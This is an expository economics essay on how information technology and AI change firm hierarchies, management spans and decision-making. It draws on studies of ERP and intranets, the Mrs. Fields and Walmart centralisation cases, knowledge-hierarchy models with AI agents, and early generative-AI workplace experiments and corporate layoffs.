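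Bloom and colleagues counted two kinds of software as information tools. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software gives managers information by combining a company's records of orders, stocks, production and finance in one system. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) software helps factory workers solve production problems. The study's communication tool was the intranet, a private network that connects a firm's sites.

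| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy | Workers' autonomy | Plant manager's span of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Higher | Not compared | Not compared |
| CAD/CAM | Not compared | Higher | Wider |
| Intranet | Lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP and about 0.19 less in firms with an intranet. If autonomy follows a bell curve, an increase of that size would move a firm from the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile. In a firm that installed both, the two effects would nearly cancel out. This may be why the number of computers per worker, a measure many earlier studies used, did not predict autonomy.

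The opposite signs also help rule out other explanations. If these tools worked mainly by helping plants coordinate with each other, both should have given plant managers more autonomy. If they mainly gave headquarters new information, both should have reduced managers' autonomy. A tendency for unusually well-run firms to buy more of every technology would not explain why one tool went with more autonomy and the other with less.

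But plant managers who already had more authority might have been more likely to want ERP. To check, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP supplier, has its headquarters. Firms nearer the town were more likely to adopt the software, and their location is unlikely to have affected plant managers' authority in any other way. With this method, the estimated effect of SAP's own software was about nine times the 0.19 in the simple comparison. The margin of error was too wide to rule out zero by the usual standard, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

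### Two chains that planned from the centre

Retailers used computers to take decisions away from their shops. In 1985 Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, began installing an expert system in its shops, a program that applies specialist knowledge to particular cases. It worked much like a very experienced manager. Expert systems spread quickly, and *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use.

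The Mrs. Fields system used forecasts of customer traffic to determine when to mix dough, what to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote co-founder Debbi Fields as saying in 1987, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." A year earlier, in the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*, she had said that success depended on people because so much of the daily work in the shops was "judgment calls".

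Her husband, Randy Fields, who helped build the system, described it to Power (2004), in *Thought Leader Interview*, as a way to put Debbi in every shop. He said it made suggestions and freed managers from paperwork to look after customers. The two accounts are compatible if the managers lost control of planning but kept it over service. Randy Fields also told Power that the purpose of future software "isn't to support managers, but to eliminate them".

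The system eliminated a lot of administrative work. According to the company history *Mrs. Fields' Original Cookies, Inc*, about 130 people worked at headquarters in 1988, when the chain had some 500 shops. After the couple bought a chain of 119 bakeries in 1987, they cut its administrative staff from 53 to three in four weeks.

But the company lost $19 million in 1988 and closed 85 shops, and in 1993 its lenders took almost 80% of it in exchange for cancelling $94 million of debt. According to the history, the causes were rapid expansion into expensive sites, a weak economy, and the founders' insistence on managing everything themselves and reluctance to franchise. Software that schedules baking does not help a firm choose sites or negotiate rents. A franchising consultant argued that the company could not supervise its shops closely enough and should have franchised them much earlier. In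 the property-rights model, owners have more reason than employees to invest effort in their shops, even with a better baking schedule.

Walmart centralised on a much larger scale. In 1987 it began connecting its shops by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where managers could then see sales of each item as they happened. A system called Retail Link, launched by 1991, automatically produced restocking orders for each shop and shared sales data with suppliers. Managers in Bentonville decided what each shop would stock and how much, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the whole network as behaving like a single warehouse run from the centre.

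Hayek's "man on the spot" knew what sold locally. Walmart's tills recorded much of the same information without anyone having to put it into words. Headquarters in Bentonville could act on it because restocking is a routine decision that a shop makes thousands of times. The network moved decision rights from the shops to headquarters, but Walmart did not have to take over its suppliers. It kept buying from manufacturers, and sharing its data with them made them easier to deal with.

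### Larger firms and more concentrated industries

Chains like these gradually displaced independent shops. The four largest firms took less than 15% of US retail sales in the 1970s and take more than 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees made over half of all sales in 1982, but about a quarter by 2017. Across the US private sector, the four largest firms' share of an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s.

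National retail concentration can rise without leaving shoppers less choice, because a big chain that enters a town may add a competitor. But *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration* (Smith and Ocampo, 2025) found that local concentration rose in parallel with national concentration. It attributes most of the national increase to chains expanding into new areas.

Brynjolfsson, who had linked IT to smaller firms in 1994, later found the opposite. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied about 5,000 US firms. Those that invested more in IT had higher sales, while the effect on employment was smaller and less certain, a pattern they call "scale without mass". In their model, a firm uses IT to copy the routines of its best branch to all the others, much as Randy Fields wanted to copy Debbi's way of running a store.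 Consistent with the model, firms that spent more on IT per worker had more branches and operated in more places.

In an earlier version of the work, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang used data from 2004 to 2013 and found that an extra $60 of IT spending per worker was associated with two more employees and $1 million more revenue per firm. For a firm of 1,000 people, that spending is only $60,000. Such a large return suggests that firms that spend more on IT also differ in other ways, such as how well they train people to use it. The revenue gains were clear only among larger firms, which can spread the fixed cost of a system over more sales.

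Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, attributes most of the growth in industry concentration to proprietary IT, systems that a firm keeps for its own use. American firms were spending about $250 billion a year on such software, and the top four firms in each industry gained the most from it. Walmart would have had less of an advantage if every retailer could have bought its system.

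These two studies are not fully independent, because both test for causation by comparing industries with more and fewer desk-based jobs, since people at desks tend to use computers. If desk-heavy industries became more concentrated for some other reason, both results would be too high.

The Mrs. Fields and Walmart cases show decisions moving to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite rising concentration as early evidence of this shift, but market shares do not show who makes the decisions. A chain can double its share of sales and still let each store manager choose the stock. To find out who decides, researchers have to ask people in the firms, as Bloom and colleagues did.

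### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of industries and years. Slides from Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2025) show that the average manufacturing firm has shrunk over recent decades, while the average firm in retail, wholesale and services has grown. Firm size is also a poor measure of whether firms make or buy what they need, which was the subject of the 1987 forecast. For example, a chain that closes its kitchen, buys its cakes from a supplier and opens 50 more shops relies more on markets but also becomes a larger firm.

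Computers, like Coase's telephone, lower both the cost of coordinating work inside a firm and the cost of buying it on the market. Which saving is larger depends on what the firm does, so IT may have no single effect for studies to find.

The timing of a study also affects its results, because firms reorganise slowly. Walmart connected its shops years before it launched Retail Link, and the fall in firm size that Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues reported also came some time after firms invested in the technology. A study done too early will measure firms that have paid for the technology but still work in the old way.

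Finally, firms choose their technology. Large firms have more reason to buy an expensive system, so size can lead to IT spending as well as result from it. These choices can also hide an effect. Bloom and colleagues point out that firms with independent plants may find ERP harder to introduce, because the plants have to merge their databases. A simple comparison would then understate how much autonomy the software gives plant managers.

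### What carries over to AI

Copying costs little whether a person or a machine makes the decisions. A chain with a good forecasting model can use it in every shop at little extra cost, which favours chains with many shops. Bessen's result suggests that this advantage will be smaller if competitors can rent an equally good model. The distinction between information tools and communication tools also remains useful. An assistant that explains oven faults to a baker reduces her need to ask an expert, while one that summarises her shift for head office makes her easier to supervise. A survey that recorded only whether the bakery uses AI would not distinguish between the two.

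The finding that information tools give people more autonomy is less certain to carry over to AI, because it depends on people using the information to make decisions themselves. Bloom and colleagues also worked out what happens if a machine takes over tasks instead. Suppose a worker handles the most common 80% of problems and a manager handles the rest. If a machine takes over the most routine 30%, the worker's share falls to 50% and the manager's stays at 20%. The machine narrows the worker's job without giving the manager more decisions to make.

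The split also depends on machines taking over only routine work. Randy Fields expected to need fewer managers, but he still thought people were best at unusual decisions. ERP and the Mrs. Fields system left those decisions to people, so their record cannot show what happens to managers when a machine can handle them too.

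## Adding AI to models of hierarchy and decision-making, 2018 to 2026

In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described advances in machine learning as a fall in the cost of predicting things such as demand. In their account, people still make the decisions but have better forecasts. In later models, AI can do whole jobs or answer questions that workers would otherwise take to an expert.

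### When one better decision spoils another

*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) showed that a forecasting tool can improve one decision but leave another mismatched with it. Suppose a cake shop chooses one cake to promote each day, while a kitchen across town decides which cake to bake in quantity. The tool would help the shop choose, but it could also leave the kitchen baking the wrong cake.

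In their model, the shop's choice is worth α if it suits that day's customers, and the kitchen's choice is worth γ if it matches the shop's. One cake, the usual best seller, is the right choice on a share ρ of days. A firm is modular if it can earn α and γ separately, for example because customers will still buy a second-best cake that is in stock. In a tightly linked firm, nothing sells unless the cake is both right and in stock, but getting both right earns β, which is more than α and γ together. With m for the degree of modularity, from 0 to 1, the firm earns

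R = m(α × right + γ × match) + (1 − m)(β × right × match)

where "right" and "match" are each 1 if the firm succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Without a forecast, the shop should promote the best seller every day. The kitchen knows this and always bakes it, so the two never need to talk. With a perfect forecast, the shop promotes a different cake on some days. The kitchen can't tell which days or which cake, so it should still bake the best seller.

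The table gives average daily earnings if the best seller is right on 60% of days. In the last column, whenever the shop departs from the best seller, it sends the kitchen a message that costs $10.

| Type of firm | No AI | AI, no messages | AI and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, α = $100, γ = $60 | $120 | $136 | $156 |
| Modular, α = $60, γ = $100 | $136 | $120 | $156 |
| Tightly linked, β = $200 | $120 | $120 | $196 |

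In the first row, AI corrects the shop's choice on 40% of days. This adds $40 on average, but the kitchen's choice no longer matches on those days, which costs $24. In the second row, the gain is $24 and the loss is $40, so the firm is better off without AI. The tightly linked firm gains nothing because the right cake is not in stock whenever the shop departs from the best seller. In general, AI without messages adds m(1 − ρ)(α − γ), which is positive only if the firm is at least partly modular and α is larger than γ.

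The economist Timothy Bresnahan argued in 2020 that modular firms would adopt AI first. His example was Amazon, which can change how it recommends products without rebuilding the rest of its store. His claim holds in the model as long as firms do not reorganise. Once the shop and kitchen can communicate, AI adds $76 a day to the tightly linked firm, compared with $36 and $20 for the two modular ones. Agrawal and his co-authors give Stitch Fix as an example of a tightly linked firm. It chooses clothes for its customers and posts them, and it earns little from having an item in stock if the customer sends it back. Tightly linked firms have more to gain from AI, but they have to set up the communication first, which takes time.

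In this model, the shop still chooses the promotion and the kitchen still chooses what to bake, so better forecasts alone do not require a headquarters that makes both decisions.

### AI agents that do the work themselves

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) added AI agents to Garicano's knowledge hierarchy, in which experts have limited time to answer workers' questions. AI loosens this limit because a model can learn tacit knowledge from examples, and firms can then run as many copies as their computing power allows.

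Each person in the model has knowledge z between 0 and 1, the share of problems that person can solve. A firm is either one person working alone or one expert with a team of workers who all have the same knowledge. Each question takes up a fraction h of the expert's time, so her span of control is again n = 1/(h(1 − z)), where z is the workers' knowledge. All AI agents have the same knowledge, z_AI, which is less than 1. An agent can do whatever a person with that knowledge can, whether working alone, working under an expert or answering questions.

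Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with people's time, so there are more AI agents than people can work with, and some agents work alone. What an agent can earn alone sets its rental price. If a finished job is worth $100, an agent that can solve 85% of problems earns $85 on average by itself, so nobody can rent it for less.

They call AI "basic" if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI, and "advanced" if it knows as much as someone who was an expert. In their numerical example, people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and answering a question takes an expert half a period. Basic AI solves 42.5% of problems and advanced AI solves 85%. The results below come from solving the model's equations for that example, with jobs worth $100 each. The last two rows are for AI that can only give advice. Spans of control include both people and AI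 agents.

| AI in the economy | People who are experts | Pay of the least knowledgeable person | Pay of the most knowledgeable person | Widest span of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | $36 | $158 | 8 |
| Basic, can work alone | 47% | $27 | $200 | 3 |
| Advanced, can work alone | 15% | $43 | $200 | 13 |
| Basic, advice only | 19% | $43 | $156 | 10 |
| Advanced, advice only | 2% | $85 | $124 | 112 |

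Basic AI that can work alone takes over routine jobs. The best experts switch to directing AI agents, and the most knowledgeable workers become experts or work for themselves. Those who remain workers get help from less knowledgeable experts than before.

The least knowledgeable person in the example can't solve anything alone, so she asks an expert about every job and uses half of the expert's time. Before AI, her expert can solve 76% of problems and earns $81. Her jobs bring in $76 on average, and she keeps $36 after paying half of the expert's earnings. With basic AI, her new expert can solve only 53% of problems and earns $53, which leaves her $27. The help she gets is cheaper, but not by enough to make up for its lower quality. In this example, people who can solve more than 48% of problems gain and everyone else loses.

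Advanced AI moves people the other way. The least knowledgeable third of people now ask AI agents for help, and the weakest human experts return to routine work. A person who can't solve anything alone now has an 85% chance of finishing each job. She pays $42.50 for half an agent's time and keeps the remaining $42.50. People who can solve fewer than 63% or more than 95% of problems gain, and those in between lose. Whether the AI is basic or advanced, people whose knowledge equals the AI's lose, because an agent is a perfect substitute for them.

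The most knowledgeable person earns $200 whether she directs basic or advanced agents. She can direct only about 3.5 basic agents, but she raises the average value of each one's work from $42.50 to $100. She can direct 13 advanced agents, but she adds only $15 to the value of each one's work. If AI could solve every problem, she would have nothing to add, and Ide and Talamàs find that people like her would then lose from AI.

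In the December 2024 version of their paper, Ide and Talamàs measure firm size by output. Basic AI raises the number of firms with an expert and a team from 24 to 47 for every 100 people, but the largest and smallest of these firms both become smaller. The largest spans of control shrink because the workers who needed the least help have left to become experts or work alone. Advanced AI makes both the largest and the smallest firms bigger. If the AI is capable enough, the largest firms each consist of one person directing AI agents, an extreme form of the "scale without mass" that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among heavy users of IT.

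So the same model predicts smaller or larger firms, depending on how AI's knowledge compares with people's. Becoming an expert takes more knowledge in an economy with better communications or more knowledgeable people, so one AI system can be basic there but advanced in a poorer country.

Ide and Talamàs cite two pieces of evidence that fit their account of basic AI. In a 2022 survey of more than 200 lawyers who work on mergers, most agreed that automating tasks such as document review lets junior lawyers do more complex work. A study of investment banks found that junior analysts had less contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks they used to share. Ide and Talamàs call this evidence anecdotal. The survey, run by a company that sells legal technology, recorded lawyers' opinions rather than changes in their firms.

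### AI that can only advise

Technical limits or regulation may prevent AI from finishing jobs without a person. An AI agent that cannot work alone earns nothing when nobody is using it, so its advice is free when computing power is plentiful. The least knowledgeable person can keep the full $85 that advanced AI helps her earn, instead of paying half of it to use the AI. Even basic AI leaves her with $43, more than the $36 she had with a much better human expert, because the human had to be paid. But nobody would use AI that could solve fewer than 36% of problems, even for free.

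Advice-only AI competes with experts but not with workers, so it always moves people from expert roles into routine work. Each remaining expert directs more workers because those workers are more knowledgeable. If the AI is advanced, some workers can solve about 98% of problems themselves, so one expert can direct 112 of them. The largest firms grow whether the AI is basic or advanced, while the smallest shrink if it is basic and grow if it is advanced.

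When AI can only give advice, the most knowledgeable people always earn less than they would if it could also work alone. Compared with having no AI, they can gain or lose, and in this example they lose. Total output is also lower than it would be if AI could work alone, because some computing power sits idle. A government that restricted AI to advice would therefore reduce output but make pay more equal.

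These results depend partly on the assumption that a worker can ask for help only once and so must choose between AI and a person. If workers could ask AI first and then a person without any penalty to themselves, everyone who knew less than the AI would consult it. Ide and Talamàs find that the least knowledgeable people would still prefer advice-only AI, and the most knowledgeable would prefer AI that can work alone.

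Employment depends more on another assumption in the main model, that there are always more jobs than people and agents to do them, so everyone has work. In an extension with so much computing power that jobs run out, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

### Which tasks stay in the same job

Ide and Talamàs treat a job as one problem that either a person or an AI agent solves. Most real jobs combine several tasks, and employers rarely buy those tasks one at a time. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that the effect of AI depends both on which tasks it can do and on how costly it is to separate them from the rest of the job.

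In their model, a job has two tasks. AI can help a person who does both, or it can do one and leave the other to a person. If the tasks are easy to separate, which they call a weak bundle, AI does one and the person's job becomes narrower. Employment is then at risk if customers would not buy much more of the product at a lower price. In a strong bundle, where the tasks are hard to separate, AI makes the person better at the whole job but does not replace her in either task.

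Princeton's notes on a talk about AI and jobs list reasons why a bundle of tasks may be strong. The tasks may need precise timing, or doing one task may teach a worker something she needs for another. An employer may also be able to measure only the tasks' combined result, a problem Holmström studied in teams. The notes give the example of radiologists. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to displace them, but radiology is now among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. This fits the theory, though growing demand for scans could also keep radiologists in work.

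AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs even when it does not take over any of the tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a 2026 paper on AI automation, weighs the skill wasted when one worker does several tasks against the time lost to hand-offs when the tasks are split. As a simple example, suppose a bakery's wedding cakes take four hours a day to design and four hours to pack. A designer earns $40 an hour and a packer earns $15. If the designer also packs, the bakery wastes $25 an hour for four hours, or $100. If it employs both, each spends an hour on the hand-off, which costs $55, so two jobs are cheaper. Now suppose AI lets someone paid $20 an hour do the designing. Combining the jobs then wastes only $20, while the hand-off costs $35, so one job is cheaper.

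AI also made the hand-off easier, but it reduced wasted skill by more. With other numbers, the jobs could become more separate. The comparison resembles Coase's, but it sets the boundary between two jobs instead of two firms. Tasks that are easy to hand to a colleague may also be easy to outsource.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, focuses on the context lost when one person hands work to another. AI that only reduces this loss, for instance by briefing the second person well, can change which tasks belong in the same job. He also finds that small improvements in technology can move the boundaries between jobs, noticeably changing what people do while saving the firm very little. If a firm has already set these boundaries where its costs are lowest, moving them slightly barely changes those costs. Researchers who look only for cost savings could therefore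 miss a reorganisation.

Gans also shows that a bundle may protect one job at the expense of another. Suppose a senior lawyer has a junior who checks citations. If AI can do the checking but someone has to oversee it, the senior lawyer may take on that task, and the junior's job may disappear.

These theories go beyond the available evidence. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a November 2026 study of freelance projects, notes that little direct evidence still exists on how AI changes which tasks are combined in real projects.

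### Choosing a person or an AI for each level

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) gives a rule for assigning a given set of tasks to people or AI at each level of a hierarchy. The rule is to use AI when it costs less than a person. A person's cost includes pay, skill, and the risk of errors, absence or resignation. The cost of AI includes running it, the capability the task requires, a share of the cost of developing it, and the risk of unreliable results, legal breaches or damage to the firm's reputation.

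Suppose an employee costs $6 for each refund request and makes mistakes that cost another $1 on average, for a total of $7. An AI system costs $2 to run and $3 in mistakes for each request, plus $100,000 to develop. If the firm handles 20,000 requests, the development cost adds $5 to each, so AI costs $10 per request and the firm keeps the employee. At 100,000 requests, the development cost falls to $1 each, and AI costs $6. The costs are equal at 50,000 requests. Just above that number, the cheapest choice is to give AI all the requests, so a small change in costs can cause an abrupt change in who does the work. People and AI will share a task if their costs are equal or if the firm must keep a minimum share of human work. A firm may also use people for some tasks and AI for others.

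Banerjee and colleagues also derive conditions under which AI leads to fewer layers of management. If the firm removes a layer but keeps the same number of workers, spans of control have to widen. A firm with 1,000 workers and three levels of managers, each directing ten people, would need spans of about 32 with two levels. But the result that AI reduces layers relies on an assumption very close to that conclusion, namely that a firm with AI can remove a layer from any hierarchy deeper than the best all-human one without raising its costs. The model also does not explain how managers handle information or unusual problems, which is the reason for having managers in Garicano's model.

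Banerjee and colleagues' result on middle managers also depends on how the savings from replacing a person, and the difficulty of doing so, change between levels of a hierarchy. The middle is most exposed if, for example, replacing a person saves more money at higher levels but is also harder there. Firms may then save too little at the bottom to make replacement worthwhile, and be unable to replace much of the work at the top.

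### What happens when the assumptions fail

Ide and Talamàs rank all problems on a single scale of difficulty. Anyone who can solve 80% of problems can solve everything that someone at 60% can, and two people at 80% can solve exactly the same ones. An AI agent at 80% is therefore no help to a person at 80%. But if their failures were unrelated, they could solve up to 96% between them. AI advice could then be valuable even to people who know as much as the AI overall. It would also be harder to call an AI system basic or advanced if it solved problems that experts can't but failed at some that workers find easy. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, allow for several skills and find that the effect of automation on a person's wage depends on that person's whole set of skills.

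Both of the main models also assume honesty. In the model of Agrawal and his co-authors, the shop and the kitchen both want to maximise total profit, so the kitchen can trust the shop's messages. If the shop's manager earned a bonus on almond cakes, she might claim too often that the forecast favours them. If the kitchen then stopped believing her, the tightly linked firm would go back to earning $120 a day instead of $196. The firm could prevent her from altering the forecast by sending it directly to the kitchen, but she might still influence the sales records it is based on. In the model of Ide and Talamàs, everyone can see exactly how much each person and AI agent knows, so an expert cannot exaggerate her ability and a firm cannot buy an agent that is worse than advertised.

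The workers and agents in that model also know when they have failed. They ask for help with the problems they cannot solve, and nobody needs to check the rest. Suppose instead that an AI agent's wrong answers look just like its right ones, so an expert has to check every job. If each check takes a fraction k of her period, her span of control falls to

n = 1/(h(1 − z_AI) + k)

In the example with advanced AI, the most knowledgeable person directs 13 agents and earns $200 when checking takes no time. If each check takes a twentieth of her period and agents still rent for $85, she can direct only eight and earns $120. If it takes a tenth, she can direct fewer than six and earns $86, less than the $100 she would earn working alone. With basic agents, the same slow check would still leave her $148, because she adds much more to each job. Slow checking can therefore remove the gain from directing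 very capable agents while directing weaker ones is still worthwhile.

Banerjee and colleagues include the cost of unreliable AI as a fixed amount for each task, so a firm in their model cannot reduce its mistakes by spending more on checking.

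## What firms have changed since generative AI arrived, 2023 to 2026

Within a year of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, many office workers were using generative AI (models that produce text, code or images). In *AI Will Transform Business, Not Just Jobs*, the economist Diane Coyle (2026) argues that people have worried about lost jobs and paid too little attention to how AI will change companies. Because AI is an information technology, she expects it to affect how firms make decisions, and therefore how they organise themselves. Earlier digital technology helped firms replace in-house production with global supply chains and remove layers of management.

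Coyle writes that firms could become flatter and contract out more work, using AI agents to ease negotiations and monitor suppliers. Or they could recentralise, because AI may capture tacit knowledge. Her example of such knowledge comes from a London Underground engineer who realised that Victoria line trains needed extra grease on their wheels because of the track's unusual curves. The engineer retired without passing this on, and the trains began to break down more often.

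To test her argument, we have to separate changes in coordination from changes in what one person produces. If a bakery's marketing assistant writes adverts twice as fast with AI, the bakery gets more adverts but its organisation stays the same. If the assistant also stops asking the head baker which cakes to advertise, the two are coordinating differently.

### One person with AI, or two people without

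*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with a human colleague. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble each spent a day developing an idea for their own business unit, such as a new product or package. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side, as the company's early-stage teams do. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

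| Who did the work | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Chance of a top-10% proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 0 | 6% |
| Two people, no AI | 0.24 | 10% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 8% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15% |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations moves a proposal from the middle of the ranking to about the 64th percentile. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, using half as much working time. Only pairs with AI were clearly more likely to produce an outstanding proposal than people working alone without it.

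The content of the proposals is more relevant to coordination than their quality. R&D staff working alone without AI leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards marketing ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Firms pair the two functions to combine their knowledge, and the chatbot did part of this. It also helped people who rarely develop products. Those working alone with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than similar people without it, while pairing them with a colleague made almost no difference. This fits Garicano's knowledge hierarchy, which predicts that workers need fewer human experts once they have another source of answers.

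Human colleagues still helped people choose among ideas. Everyone in the study had to produce five ideas and develop one. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people using AI. A firm that replaced its pairs with individuals using chatbots might therefore get better ideas but choose less well among them.

In the Procter & Gamble experiment, the researchers decided who worked with whom, and the company did not reorganise. The task ended with a written proposal, so nobody had to persuade a factory to make the product or a sales team to sell it. The experiment shows that AI can supply part of what a colleague contributes at the start of a project, but not whether the company would need fewer teams to finish one.

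### Developers who worked with fewer people

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied software developers who could choose for themselves how to work. In June 2022 GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, opened its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to the public. It gave free access to developers who ran the most popular open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and change, and ranked the projects by a secret formula. The researchers compared developers just above and just below the cut-off, who should have been similar in other ways. Their sample covered about 50,000 leading developers from July 2022 to July 2024.

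Among developers with free access, coding's share of recorded activity rose 5.4 percentage points from about 44%. The share for project management, which includes answering users' queries and reviewing other people's code, fell 10 points from about 40%. These developers also worked in projects with 17 fewer collaborators, against a baseline of 22. They coordinated less with others because they added more code directly and asked fewer colleagues to review it.

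However, the effect is too large to come only from the extra developers who used Copilot because it was free. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only about six percentage points, so project management would have had to fall by more than 160 percentage points among those extra users, which is impossible. Copilot may also have affected their collaborators, or the projects on either side of the cut-off may have differed in some other way. The size and cause of the effect are therefore uncertain.

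Open-source developers also have more freedom than most employees. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar results for developers who used a company email address, and suggest that AI could flatten hierarchies. But a company can require a review of every code change, even if its programmers would rather work alone.

### Less email, the same meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The researchers gave a random half of the workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts emails and summarises messages and meetings. It is a different product from GitHub Copilot. Microsoft's software recorded how both groups spent their time over six months. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft.

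Before the experiment, the average worker spent nearly 12 hours a week on email. Workers who were given Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks cut it by 3.6 hours, or 31%, but replied to about as many conversations as before. They spent as long in meetings, although they used Copilot most there, and they didn't take on a different mix of tasks.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed what they could change alone. A worker can deal with her inbox however she likes, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The experiment therefore found that individuals saved time, but not that they coordinated in a new way. But in Radner's model, the time managers need for reading limits what they can do, so a firm whose managers read faster might eventually need fewer of them.

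The experiment was unlikely to detect a change in how teams work, because a typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Even in the half of the sample with the most access, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. Use also varied widely by firm, with the average participant using Copilot in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A participant's firm predicted use better than their industry or kind of work did.

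AI use has since spread, but unevenly. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports that about half of American workers were using AI in January 2026. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that workers in many occupations used AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half did. Uneven use limits how teams can coordinate with AI, because an AI summary cannot replace a meeting if half the team never opens it.

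In all three studies, AI helped people with work they finished themselves. This use of AI is closest to the advice-only AI in Ide and Talamàs's model. AI agents that finish jobs alone could change firms in other ways.

### Fewer adverts for organising skills

A company that expects AI to take over some of its organising may stop hiring people to do it. To test this, Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Deprioritization*, examined about 11 million job adverts from 1,820 listed US companies. They measured how adverts changed from the year before ChatGPT's release to the year after it, and compared companies in industries where language models could affect more of the work with companies in less exposed industries. The table shows the change at the more exposed companies relative to the others.

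| Skill mentioned in the advert | Change in number of adverts |
|---|---|
| Monitoring employees' work | −23.2% |
| Dividing work into tasks and scheduling it | −23.0% |
| Written communication, such as reports | −21.4% |
| Coordinating people or teams | −21.3% |
| Solving unexpected operational problems | −19.0% |
| Live communication, such as meetings | −18.5% |
| Choosing staff, assigning work, designing incentives or settling conflicts | No clear change |

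The more exposed companies also advertised fewer management jobs relative to other jobs, which is what we would expect if each manager were going to direct more people. Devigili and colleagues give a reason for wider spans of control that Garicano's model leaves out. In his formula, a manager's span depends on how long an average question takes. But questions arrive at random, and some have to wait while she deals with others. The standard formula for the average wait in such a queue is

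wait = s × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2

where s is the average time a question takes, ρ is the share of her time that she is busy, and c is the standard deviation of the time per question divided by its average.

Suppose a manager of 18 people spends 15 minutes on the average question and is busy 80% of the time. If most questions are quick but a few take very long, so that c is 1, people wait an hour on average. If AI made every question take exactly 15 minutes, c would be 0 and the average wait would fall to half an hour. If the manager then took on two more people, she would be busy 89% of the time and the wait would return to an hour. She could therefore manage more people even if the average question took as long as before.

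Job adverts show what companies planned, not how many people each manager directs. Adverts that mentioned dividing up work fell by about 23% in the first three months after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any company could have reorganised around it. Devigili and colleagues interpret their results as early signs of what firms expected AI to do.

Another possible cause is the slowdown in white-collar hiring in 2023, after interest rates rose, because industries with a lot of office work are also the most exposed to language models. But the falls in job adverts for coordination and for dividing up work remained when the researchers controlled for each company's total number of adverts, so a general hiring slowdown does not fully explain them.

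Imas and colleagues describe today's organisation charts as flatter, but they also see steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work across teams. Both can be true if firms want fewer managers to schedule and monitor work but still need people to decide who does what and to settle disputes. The number of job adverts asking for these last two skills did not clearly change.

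### Two companies that cut management layers

In September 2024 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, asked the company's senior teams to raise the ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He wanted faster decisions and complained about meetings held to prepare for other meetings. He did not give AI as the reason. If the number of individual contributors stays the same, a 15% higher ratio means about 13% fewer managers. Amazon could also reach the target without dismissing anyone, by making some managers individual contributors.

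A year later, in October 2025, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts and brought AI into its explanation. Beth Galetti, a senior executive, told staff that AI was letting companies innovate much faster and that Amazon needed fewer layers. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really driven by money or, for now, by AI. He said rapid growth had left the company with too many layers. Amazon's workforce had doubled from about 800,000 at the end of 2019 to 1.6 million two years later, although most employees worked in warehouses and delivery. In January 2026 the company announced another 16,000 corporate cuts.

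In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, co-founder of Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, said that it would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He said that AI tools, used by smaller and flatter teams, had changed what it takes to build and run a company. But Block had employed fewer than 4,000 people at the end of 2019. Dorsey acknowledged that it had hired too many people during the pandemic because he had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, though he said the company had corrected this in 2024.

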